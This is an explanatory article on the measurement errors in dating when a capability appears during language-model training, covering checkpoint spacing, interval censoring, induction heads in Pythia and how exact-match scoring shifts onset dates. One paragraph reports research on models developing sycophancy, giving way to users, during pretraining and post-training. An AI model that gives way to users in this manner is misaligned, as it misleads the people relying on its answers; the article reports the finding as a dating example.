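# Measurement errors in dating when a capability appears during AI training

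## What it means to date a capability

Large language models acquire their abilities over weeks or months of training. To find when a given ability appeared, researchers save copies of the model during training, give each copy the same test, and look for the first one that does well enough. They date the ability to that copy, measuring time in training steps or amount of text rather than days. This date can be wrong if, for example, the copies are far apart in training or the test gives no credit for answers that are nearly right.

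### Training runs and checkpoints

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. Pretraining is the first part of training and uses the most computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a "base model", which developers then refine in post-training.

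At each step of training, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss, and changes the parameters slightly in a direction that should reduce it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens in the batch. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

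The learning rate sets how large each change is, and developers vary it over the run according to a schedule. The baseline runs in *ArchSpace* (2026), a project on language-model architectures, follow a common pattern. The rate climbs during the first 2,000 steps (warmup) and falls to a tenth of its peak over the last 20% of the run (cooldown). A copy of the model from the middle of such a run therefore differs from a copy from the end in learning rate as well as in how much text the model has seen.

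A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so that others could study how models change during training. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained starting point, ten early checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward.

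Steps are a poor unit for comparing runs because batch sizes differ. They can also mislead within a single run if the batch size changes. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which documents an open model for mathematics and search, reports checkpoint positions in tokens because its batch size changed during training, so steps did not all cover the same amount of text.

Current runs also have more phases than Pythia's. The models in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, training on 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long texts, and then post-training. Their developers released all the intermediate checkpoints.

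### Emergence across sizes and within a run

"Emergence" has two meanings in this literature. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point in their graphs is a separate model. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped sharply at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat the scale at which an ability appears as fixed. Better data, for instance, might lower it. This is still the standard definition. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it but adds that some researchers attribute the suddenness to the choice of score.

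Dating a capability uses the other meaning, which concerns changes in a single model during its training. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes an early case from the first GPT model. At some point in training, the model's success at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative jumped, though it had not been trained specifically for that task.

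Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in training at which Pythia models first completed a repeated string correctly. They compared five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size that started from different random parameters. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to complete the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, though the date varied among runs of the same size.

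That last finding suggests how the two meanings connect. A small model may count as lacking an ability only because its training ended too early. A graph of finished models cannot show whether the model would have learned the task with more training.

### Why dates are wanted

If researchers know when a behaviour appeared, they can examine the data the model was trained on shortly before. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia so that researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then. They also tested how changing the data affects behaviour. They retrained models over the last 7% or 21% of the run with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and bias on a targeted test went down.

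*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to models' tendency to give way to users. Some models gave way a great deal even during pretraining, but the pattern of questions on which they did so bore little resemblance to the finished model's. The similarity was at most 0.15, on a scale where the finished model scores 1. The finished model's pattern formed in post-training. The behaviour therefore had two dates, one for how much the model gave way and one for which questions it gave way on, and these dates lead an investigator to different training data.

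Others date capabilities to learn the order in which they appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 91 simple tasks on checkpoints from four model families and ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed a fixed level. The rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Some tasks were chains of simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its -ing form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than its components. In three cases it appeared before both of them. All three involved giving a word's first letter, so the test for that task may be flawed.

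A third use is forecasting. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and watched for a component that attends to the previous token, a known precursor of induction heads (the circuits with which models copy repeated text). The precursor gave a median of 975 steps' notice of the copying ability, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

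Different errors matter for each of these uses. An error that delays every date by the same amount preserves the order in which capabilities appear, but it can place a behaviour in the training phase after the one that produced it. An error that delays the dates for only some tasks, such as those with long answers, also distorts that order. A forecaster who calibrates on late dates will keep predicting that capabilities appear later than they do.

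### Onset, rise time and the example run

Onset is the point in training at which a capability counts as having appeared, under a stated rule. Rise time is the amount of training between a low score and a high one, and "abrupt" means that the rise time is short. Writers often combine a claim about onset with one about rise time, as in "the ability suddenly appeared at step 1,000", but the two claims need separate evidence.

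An invented learning curve makes the difference easy to compute. Suppose that at step t a model's chance of getting any one answer token right is

p(t) = t / (t + 1000).

This is the example run. It describes no real model and serves only for illustration.

| Step | Chance of getting one token right |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 |
| 99,000 | 0.99 |

This curve has no sudden change. The odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), equal t/1000, so every step adds the same small amount to them. The probability p rises fastest at the start and more slowly after that. Plotted against steps on a logarithmic axis, the same curve is S-shaped and centred on step 1,000, which a hasty reader could mistake for a transition.

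Onset and rise time can vary independently. If onset requires a chance of at least 0.5, the example run's onset is step 1,000. With low and high scores of 0.1 and 0.9, its rise lasts from step 111 to step 9,000, a rise time of about 8,900 steps. A model whose chance stays at 0.05 until step 990 and then climbs in a straight line to 0.95 at step 1,010 would have the same onset but a rise time of under 20 steps. Starting the example run's curve 50,000 steps later would move its onset to step 51,000 without changing its rise time.

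The formula also shows how an ability can emerge across model sizes without an abrupt change during any run. If a smaller model follows the same curve with 1,000,000 in place of 1,000, and both runs stop at step 100,000, the larger model gets 99% of tokens right and the smaller one 9%. A graph with one point per finished model would show an ability that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks, although both improved smoothly throughout training.

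Published studies differ in whether they examine when a capability appears, how abruptly it appears, or both. Liu and colleagues state that they are interested in the order in which tasks become feasible, not how sharp each change is, so their results are compatible with both slow and fast rises. Howe also needed onsets, and found that they fell between step 5,650 and step 7,400 in runs that differed only in their random seed. One run therefore provides only one sample of the onset, and describing when models of this kind learn to copy requires several runs. Baherwani and colleagues make claims about both onset and abruptness. They estimate the onset as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that answers correctly and the one before it. They argue separately that the change is abrupt, because the probability of the correct token stays very low and then leaps between those two checkpoints.

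All of these onset rules date a capability by its first success, which makes sense only if the capability then stays. Baherwani and colleagues checked that it did on their tasks, but this isn't guaranteed in general. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found models that switch back and forth between shallow pattern-matching and real generalization throughout pretraining.

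### What goes into a measured curve

Nobody observes p(t) directly. What researchers have is a score for each checkpoint, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a definition that shows how much goes into one. Adapted to a single run, it reads

A(t) = the average of m(M_t, x, y) over test items (x, y),

where M_t is the model at step t, x is a question, y its correct answer, and m the scoring function. The choice of test items and the choice of m are part of the definition of the ability, and Zhao would have researchers treat the way they prompt the model as part of it too. Change any of these and A(t) is a different curve, with a different onset, for the same training run.

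Prompting alone can change a model's score considerably. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 54.97% on one task when the prompt held only the question, and 69.98% when it also held ten worked examples. With a pass mark of 60%, the same parameters would lack the capability under the first prompt and have it under the second. On another task the ten examples added less than three points, so there is no standard correction for the effect of the prompt.

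The date assigned to a capability also depends on the question format. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes between asking for the letter of a multiple-choice option and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer texts. The letter format is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text, so a checkpoint might well give the right answer the highest probability for some time before it can pick out the matching letter.

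The usual precaution is to hold the test fixed. The ZGCM-1 developers ran 54 checkpoints through the same test software with the same settings, so that differences between checkpoints would reflect the model. A different prompt might still have brought the ability out earlier, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, this dependence on prompts makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something. A pass shows that the capability was there by that checkpoint, while a fail is weaker evidence that it was absent.

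Scoring has a similar effect. Exact match gives credit only if every token of an answer is right, so accuracy can stay flat while the log-probability of the correct answer improves.

The learning rate affects M_t itself. While the rate is high, each update changes the parameters a lot, and a checkpoint from that part of the run may do worse on a test than the same model would after a cooldown. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on writing how-to procedures, reports a possible example. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 0.06 at step 20,000 and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, about 1.9 million steps in. After midtraining it scored 6.39. Midtraining adds new data, but in recipes like the one in *ArchSpace* it also lowers the learning rate to zero, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of such a fourfold gain comes from each.

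Checkpoints also limit how precisely a capability can be dated, because a curve has points only where someone saved the model. If a Pythia model could first do a task at step 40,300, the earliest checkpoint that can show it is the one at step 41,000. The plotting software draws a straight line between steps 40,000 and 41,000, but nothing was measured between them.

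## Choosing which checkpoints to test

Tests on checkpoints can show only that a capability appeared between the last checkpoint without it and the first checkpoint with it. Statisticians call this interval censoring. The width of the interval limits how precisely researchers can date the capability's appearance and how abrupt they can claim the change was.

### What two neighbouring checkpoints establish

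L is the last tested checkpoint without the capability, and R is the first one with it. Researchers who report R as the onset are never early, but they can be late by almost the whole gap between L and R. The midpoint, which Baherwani and colleagues use, can be wrong by up to half the gap in either direction. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between L and R, the average error is half the gap for R and a quarter of the gap for the midpoint. Readers cannot work out the width of the gap from R or the midpoint alone, so a paper that gives a single date should also give L and R.

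Some intervals are open at one end. If the earliest checkpoint already has the capability, researchers know only the latest date at which it could have appeared. If the final checkpoint still lacks it, they know only that the onset would have come later, if at all. Dropping runs that end without the capability makes the typical onset look too early. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained many small models on artificial tasks and treated each run that never learned as having an infinitely late onset. The median stays usable as long as at least half the runs succeed. When Dong reran these groups of models with twice the training time, the medians came out as predicted, but medians calculated from only the successful runs had been 15% to 19% too low.

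Rise time has a similar limit. Suppose accuracy is 0 at L and 1 at R, g steps later. Plotting software joins the two points with a line of slope 1/g, the steepest that checkpoints g steps apart can give. If g is 1,000, the slope is 0.001 per step, and the line takes 800 steps to climb from 0.1 to 0.9, even if the model learned the task in five. The data support only the conclusion that the rise took less than 1,000 steps, provided the score did not rise and fall again between L and R.

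How close together must checkpoints be to support a claim of abruptness? To say that a rise took at most w steps, researchers need a low-scoring checkpoint and a later high-scoring one no more than w steps apart. Let r be the true rise time. The nearest checkpoint before the rise may come almost g steps before it starts, and the nearest one after it almost g steps after it ends. The two can therefore be nearly r + 2g steps apart, and the spacing is sure to be fine enough only if

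r + 2g ≤ w, or g ≤ (w − r)/2.

Showing that a 100-step rise took no more than 300 steps requires a checkpoint at least every 100 steps. Measuring the rise time, rather than just putting a limit on it, requires checkpoints during the rise. Spacing checkpoints at a fifth of the rise time guarantees five of them, which here means one every 20 steps.

The acceptable gap between checkpoints depends on how the date will be used. Someone tracing a behaviour back to its training data has to search everything the model saw between L and R. In a Pythia run, 1,000 steps cover 1,024,000 sequences of text. Someone ranking capabilities by date can order two of them only if their intervals do not overlap.

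### How spacing changes the shape of a curve

The example run improves smoothly: at step t, the model's chance of getting a token right is t/(t + 1,000). Whether the improvement looks smooth depends on where the checkpoints fall. The table gives the largest difference in score between neighbouring checkpoints, first for the example run and then for the same curve delayed by 50,000 steps.

| Checkpoints | Example run | Same curve, starting at step 50,000 |
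|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Pythia's checkpoints | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Testing a checkpoint every 10,000 steps makes the gradual improvement look sudden, because the score goes from 0 to 0.91 between one checkpoint and the next. Doubling the step number each time removes this jump from the example run, because the checkpoints are close together early on, when the score is rising fastest. The delayed curve rises just as gradually, but it does so between the checkpoints at steps 32,768 and 65,536, so doubling shows a jump of 0.94. Doubling works well when a change's duration is proportional to how late it comes, but poorly when a change starts late and takes only a few thousand steps.

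Psychologists have measured the same effect in children. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) had the parents of 11 infants record daily which of 32 motor skills, such as crawling and standing, their child had performed. This gave 261 usable records, each following one skill in one child. The researchers then deleted days to imitate less frequent observation, and filled each gap with the last entry before it.

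In the daily records, only 15.7% of the skills appeared in a single step. Most switched between present and absent before settling, with an average of about 12 switches. With one observation a month, 92.7% seemed to appear in a single step. At 30-day intervals, the estimated onset dates were wrong by 15 days on average, and 59% were late. Early estimates did not become more common as the interval grew, because the filling rule, like reporting R, counts a child's skill as present only once someone has observed it.

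Adolph and colleagues scored each skill as present or absent. For a quantity measured on a continuous scale, wide spacing can have the opposite effect and hide real jumps. Their paper cites studies in which researchers measured infants' height daily and found growth of up to 1.65 cm in one day, separated by days or weeks with none. The same children seem to grow smoothly when measured every few months. Likewise, a model that improved in several sudden steps between two checkpoints would appear on a graph as a straight, gentle slope. Wide spacing can therefore make change look more sudden or more gradual than it was, depending partly on whether the test is pass/fail or gives a graded score.

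The infant study also suggests a check that requires no extra training. Adolph and colleagues repeated each deletion from every possible starting day, because a monthly series that begins on day 1 can give a different onset from one that begins on day 2. A researcher with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps can do the same by keeping every fifth checkpoint, starting from each of the first five in turn. If the five onsets differ, or a gradual curve becomes a step, the result is sensitive to spacing at that scale. Similar onsets are less informative, because a change much shorter than 1,000 steps looks the same in the full set and the thinned ones.

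### Induction heads on the Pythia grid

Researchers have many times dated the appearance of induction heads, the components that models use to copy repeated text, and these heads appear at a point in training where Pythia's checkpoints are awkwardly placed. An attention head is a part of a model that draws information from earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head completes a repeated pattern. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A comes up again, the induction head finds the earlier A, attends to the B after it, and makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and attaches to each token information about the one before it. Howe used this previous-token head as the precursor for forecasting.

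To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row. Because the sequence is random, the model cannot predict the second copy from its knowledge of language. For each token in the second copy, they record what share of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The average is the prefix-matching score:

score = (1/n) × the sum of a(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n,

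where a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. In the sequence K 7 Q K 7 Q, for example, n is 3. The second K is at position 4, and the score counts its attention to position 2, the 7 that followed the first K. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often report the best score among all the heads in a model.

Pythia's checkpoints double in step number up to step 512, then come at every multiple of 1,000. Each checkpoint up to step 2,000 is therefore at about twice the step number of the one before. The relative spacing then gets steadily finer, from a factor of 1.5 between steps 2,000 and 3,000 to 1.007 at the end of the run. The grid is coarse in both relative and absolute terms between steps 512 and 2,000, where the step number still about doubles from one checkpoint to the next and the gaps have already grown to 488 and then 1,000 steps.

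Howe tested five sets of Pythia checkpoints from models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, some trained on data with duplicates removed. The best prefix-matching score rose from 0.019 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to 0.93 at the next checkpoint, step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). The models' advantage in predicting the second copy of a random sequence rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats (a factor of about 16,000 in probability). All five sets jumped at the same checkpoint.

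Howe considers this agreement consistent with the idea that batch size and sequence length, which were the same in all five, determine when induction heads form. However, the checkpoint spacing produces part of the agreement, because every onset after step 512 and up to step 1,000 gets the same date. In Howe's 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, the latest onset was 1.31 times as late as the earliest. If the Pythia onsets were spread equally widely, and their position relative to the checkpoints were random, all five would fall within a single gap of this width about 60% of the time. The result does show that the five onsets differed by less than a factor of two.

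The reported date also depends on how a researcher turns the two measurements into one number. Here are five ways to do it with Howe's scores, including two that draw a line between the checkpoints and take the point where it reaches 0.5.

| Rule | Step | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Last low checkpoint | 512 | 1.07 |
| Line reaches 0.5, logarithmic step axis | 729 | 1.53 |
| Midpoint | 756 | 1.59 |
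| Line reaches 0.5, ordinary step axis | 770 | 1.61 |
| First high checkpoint | 1,000 | 2.10 |

The highest date is nearly twice the lowest, although every row uses the same model and scores. The closeness of the three middle dates doesn't show that they are accurate, because they all depend on assumptions about a stretch of training that nobody observed.

This matters for Dong, who predicts when induction heads form from when the previous-token head forms. Dong dates both by interpolating between checkpoints on a logarithmic step axis, and finds that induction heads form at 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head forms. For six models outside the original fit, the median error was 5%. It ranged from 4.4% to 13% with other thresholds or an ordinary step axis. These errors are small compared with the gap between checkpoints, so they mostly measure agreement with an interpolated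 date. In Howe's data, the previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512, below Dong's threshold of 0.5. If Dong's Pythia models behaved the same way, both heads crossed the threshold between the same two checkpoints, and the 1.241 ratio depends heavily on the interpolation method.

Pythia's checkpoints also cannot show whether induction heads form abruptly. The rise took fewer than 488 steps, but the model had trained for only 512 steps before it, so the rise could have lasted almost as long as all earlier training.

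Olsson and colleagues had much better data for small models than for large ones. They trained models of one to six layers for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved 200 snapshots, one every 50 steps. They place the change in these models at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which includes about 40 snapshots. For six larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had only 15 snapshots each, or 14 for the largest, nearly all taken at step numbers that doubled each time. In most of these models, the snapshots nearest the change came at about 1, 2 and 4 billion tokens.

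The difference in spacing affects how well Olsson and colleagues can support their main claim, that induction heads form at the same time as a broad improvement in models' use of earlier text. A coincidence in time is informative when snapshots are 50 steps apart. But when each snapshot comes after twice as much training as the last, two changes a billion tokens apart could fall into the same gap, and they concede that a coincidence among 15 points is "less surprising and weaker evidence". The dense snapshots also let them test the link by changing when induction heads form. When they altered the architecture so that a head could easily use the previous token, two-layer models formed induction heads earlier, and the broad improvement came earlier too. The larger models' snapshots might not have shown a shift of less than a factor of two.

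Even in the small models, the change is abrupt only relative to the whole run. According to the paper's main text, it happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, so it lasts about as long as all the training before it. In the large models, the same amount of text is 1% to 2% of training.

### Predicting where to put checkpoints

To space checkpoints well, researchers need to know roughly when the change will happen, which is what they are trying to find out. Adolph and colleagues also discuss this circular problem. For induction heads, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a formula for estimating the timing before training starts.

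They trained models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per model. The first two came at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens. After that they saved one every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million to the end. To date the onset, they fitted three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching scores, covering the flat beginning, the rise and the plateau. They took the point where the first two lines meet as the onset. This point marks the start of the rise, so it gives an earlier date than requiring a high score would.

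Across 35 models, including six from the Pythia family, the onset in steps followed

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the batch size in sequences and C is the context length, the number of tokens in each sequence. Since each step covers B × C tokens, the onset in tokens is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size makes the capability appear after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. If two runs use different batch sizes, the one that gains the capability first when measured in steps may therefore gain it second when measured in tokens. Model size made no significant difference once the formula included batch size and context length.

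The correlation between predicted and observed onsets, in tokens, was r = .986. The correlation is high partly because the training set-ups varied so widely, from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step. Over such a range, predictions can correlate closely with the observations and still be wrong by tens of percent in a particular case. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models and used it to predict onsets in the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

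For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives an onset at about step 390, or 0.82 billion tokens, or about step 410 if the coefficients are taken to more decimal places. Howe found that the score was still near zero at step 512, so the prediction seems to be at least a fifth too early, even though the fit included Pythia models. It would still have been useful for planning. A developer might have saved a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 200 to step 1,600, a wide margin that runs from about half the predicted step to four times it. These 29 checkpoints would have reduced the gap between checkpoints around the jump from 488 steps to 50.

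The formula looks less reliable for OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because its developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The earliest one had already seen 4 billion tokens, which they thought was probably too late to catch induction heads forming. Howe's measurements suggest otherwise. Using an advantage of 2 nats on the second copy as the pass mark, Howe found these intervals:

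| Models | Last checkpoint below the mark (billions of tokens) | First checkpoint above it (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sets | 1.07 | 2.10 |
| OLMo, first generation | 8 | 12 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 | 21 |

At 8 billion tokens the first-generation OLMo model had an advantage of 0.71 nats, so its copying ability was only partly developed. If its sequences were 2,048 tokens long, like Pythia's, the formula predicts an onset at about 1.3 billion tokens. Part of the difference is due to definitions, since the formula gives the start of a rise and Howe's mark comes later. Learning rates may explain more of it. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with the same learning-rate setting, and their formula has no term for it. In Howe's experiments, halving the learning rate multiplied the time between the previous-token head and the copying ability by 2.27. The formula is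 probably best used for runs with a training recipe similar to Aoyama's.

The intervals also show that the Pythia models reached the mark after fewer tokens than the first-generation OLMo model, since its interval does not overlap with theirs. OLMo 2 could have reached it before both, between them or after both.

### Spacing, storage and re-running

The right spacing depends on when the change comes, so developers who want a general-purpose set of checkpoints have to compromise. The table compares five ways of saving checkpoints during a 143,000-step run of a 12-billion-parameter model. Each checkpoint takes up 24 gigabytes (2 bytes per parameter). The last two columns give the gap between checkpoints around an early change and a late one.

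| Checkpoints | Number | Storage (terabytes) | Gap near step 750 | Gap near step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 144 | 3.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every 50 steps | 2,861 | 69 | 50 | 50 |
| Each step number double the last | 19 | 0.5 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Each step number 10% above the last | about 110 | 2.7 | about 75 | about 10,000 |
| Pythia's checkpoints | 154 | 3.7 | 488 | 1,000 |

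Even spacing gives every event the same absolute uncertainty. This suits someone searching the training data, because the amount of text between checkpoints stays the same. Logarithmic spacing gives every event the same relative uncertainty. At 10% intervals, it would have located the start of copying in Pythia about six times more precisely with fewer checkpoints, but it would have left a gap of about 10,000 steps late in the run. Pythia's developers switched from logarithmic to even spacing at step 1,000, just when induction heads form. Continuing with logarithmic spacing at 10% intervals until the gaps reached 1,000 steps, at around step 10,000, would have avoided the problem.

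Researchers can find when a capability first appears without testing every checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search, which finds the first success among 154 checkpoints in about eight tests if the capability never disappears after it emerges. The search cannot date the capability more precisely than the interval between saved checkpoints.

Developers can also start saving checkpoints more often when a simple score, computed every few steps during training, begins to move. In Howe's experiments, the previous-token score would work as this signal. Across 80 runs, the signal came a median of 84% of the way to the appearance of the copying ability. Howe then fixed a rule before testing it on five new runs at a new learning rate. The rule was that if the signal comes at step t, copying should appear between steps 1.11t and 1.36t, and it held in all five runs. For a signal at step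 5,000, this means saving from step 5,550 to step 6,800, which would take about 50 checkpoints at one every 25 steps.

False alarms do occur in such a scheme, but they only waste storage. In an artificial language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the previous-token score triggered a warning in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. The more serious limitation is that most capabilities have no known precursor to watch.

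For those, researchers may be able to repeat part of the training. If checkpoint L includes everything needed to continue training, they can restart from it, repeat the steps up to R and save as often as they like. For induction heads in Pythia, this means repeating 488 steps, or 0.34% of the run. Saving every 10 steps would produce 48 new checkpoints and narrow the interval to 10 steps. The same approach works late in training, where a 1,000-step gap is 0.7% of the run.

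A faithful repeat needs the model's parameters and the running averages of recent updates that common training methods keep. This full saved state can take around 12 bytes per parameter, compared with the 2 bytes needed for testing. The repeat must also use the same data in the same order and the same learning rates. Even then, small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can make the two runs diverge. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two runs' scores at R. If the scores differ noticeably, the new checkpoints belong to a slightly different run, whose onset may differ from the original's. Starting again from step 0 with a new random seed does not help to date the onset in the original run, because onsets vary between seeds.

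People who study released models can test only the checkpoints the developers published, and newer models don't always have better ones. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tracked how models come to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia models, the preference began to develop before about 100 million tokens, or step 48, where the doubling checkpoints are only tens of steps apart. Olmo 3's developers released no checkpoints from near that point, so the researchers could not date the same change in that family. They could still compare when the preference levelled off in the two families, because that happened later, after at least a billion tokens.

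## Choosing the score

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, the date assigned to a capability depends on how researchers score the model's answers. Two scores computed from the same answers can give onset dates thousands of steps apart. Some researchers argue that the choice of score also explains most of the sudden jumps that others have reported.

### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about models of different sizes. Loss tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. If it falls as a power law, the chance that a model gets any one answer token right is

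p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a),

where c and a are positive constants. This chance rises smoothly with N, but exact match gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is p^L. On ten-token answers, a model that gets half its tokens right scores 0.1%, one that gets 90% right scores 35%, and one that gets 99% right scores 90%. The graph stays near zero while p climbs to a half, and only then rises.

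A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a true score of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so it will usually look the same as a model with no ability.

Multiple-choice accuracy also hides progress because it gives credit for a question only when the right option has the highest probability. With two options, the probability of the right one can rise from 0.01 to 0.49 without changing the score, while a further rise to 0.51 earns full credit. The average score over a whole test jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same time.

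Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at the larger sizes. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L predicts.

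A survey of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, found that at most 5 of its 39 scores showed possible emergence on any task. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two scores, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. This share is informative because BIG-bench often applies several scores to one task, rather than using only those two on nearly every task. For one model family, LaMDA, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

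The count of 5 in 39 is less reliable than the rest because it depends on an "emergence score", which divides a curve's total rise by the typical change between neighbouring points. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the cut-off of 100 was too strict, and that values from 20 to 100 might also count. The spacing of the points matters at least as much as the cut-off. The example run's per-token curve is smooth, yet its emergence score is about 240 with a checkpoint every 10,000 steps up to step 100,000, and about 24 with checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 65,536.

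Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made the measured abilities of image models jump suddenly, though nobody had reported such jumps in these models. Among small networks that compress and rebuild pictures, larger ones made steadily smaller errors. When the researchers instead counted the pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they gave networks that classify handwritten characters credit only for getting a whole group of characters right, they saw similar jumps.

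These experiments show that the choice of score can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They don't show that improvement is always smooth, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open that language models may have emergent abilities. They also warn about picking out striking results from many comparisons. BIG-bench has about 40 scores per task and results for about 10 model families, so a search through all the combinations will find some jumps by chance. The same applies to a researcher who tries many scores on one training run and reports the most striking curve.

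### Exact match on the example run

The argument carries over to a single model if training steps take the place of parameters. In the example run, the chance of getting a token right at step t is t/(t + 1,000), and exact match on an answer of L tokens is that chance to the power L. It reaches a level q at step

t = 1,000 / (q^(−1/L) − 1).

| Tokens in the answer | Step at 10% | Step at 50% | Step at 90% | Last step divided by first |
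|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 81 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 6,700 | 47,000 | 27 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 13,900 | 94,400 | 24 |
| 20 | 8,200 | 28,400 | 189,000 | 23 |

With a pass mark of 50%, lengthening the answer from one token to ten delays the onset from step 1,000 to about step 13,900. Each further token adds about 1,440 steps. A run as long as Pythia's 143,000 steps would end before exact match on 20-token answers reached 90%.

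On this curve, exact match mainly makes the capability look late and has a much smaller effect on abruptness. The rise from 10% to 90% spans an 81-fold increase in training steps for single tokens and a 24-fold increase for ten-token answers. That span cannot fall below about 22-fold, however long the answer. Counted in steps, the rise gets longer, from about 8,900 to about 90,500. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, the largest jump on a graph would be 0.91 for single tokens but only 0.39 for ten-token answers.

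The limit of 22 comes from the way p approaches 1. Late in the run, p is close to exp(−1,000/t), so p^L is close to exp(−1,000L/t), and a longer answer only stretches the curve along the time axis. The same is true of the power law in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, where a longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models but doesn't change the ratio between the sizes at 90% and 10%. The curve for long answers looks more sudden mainly because the flat stretch near zero has moved into the range of sizes on the graph.

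Exact match sharpens a rise when per-token accuracy, p, is still climbing fast as it nears 1. Suppose p rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. It would take 8,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%, while exact match on ten tokens would take about 1,950, from step 7,943 to step 9,895. Whether exact match produces an abrupt curve therefore depends on the shape of the per-token curve, which researchers have to measure.

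The L-th root of the exact-match score gives a quick estimate of p, the per-token accuracy. If exact match on five-token answers rises from 2% to 90% between two checkpoints, p must have risen from about 0.46 to about 0.98. That is a large change, so answer length cannot fully explain the jump in exact match.

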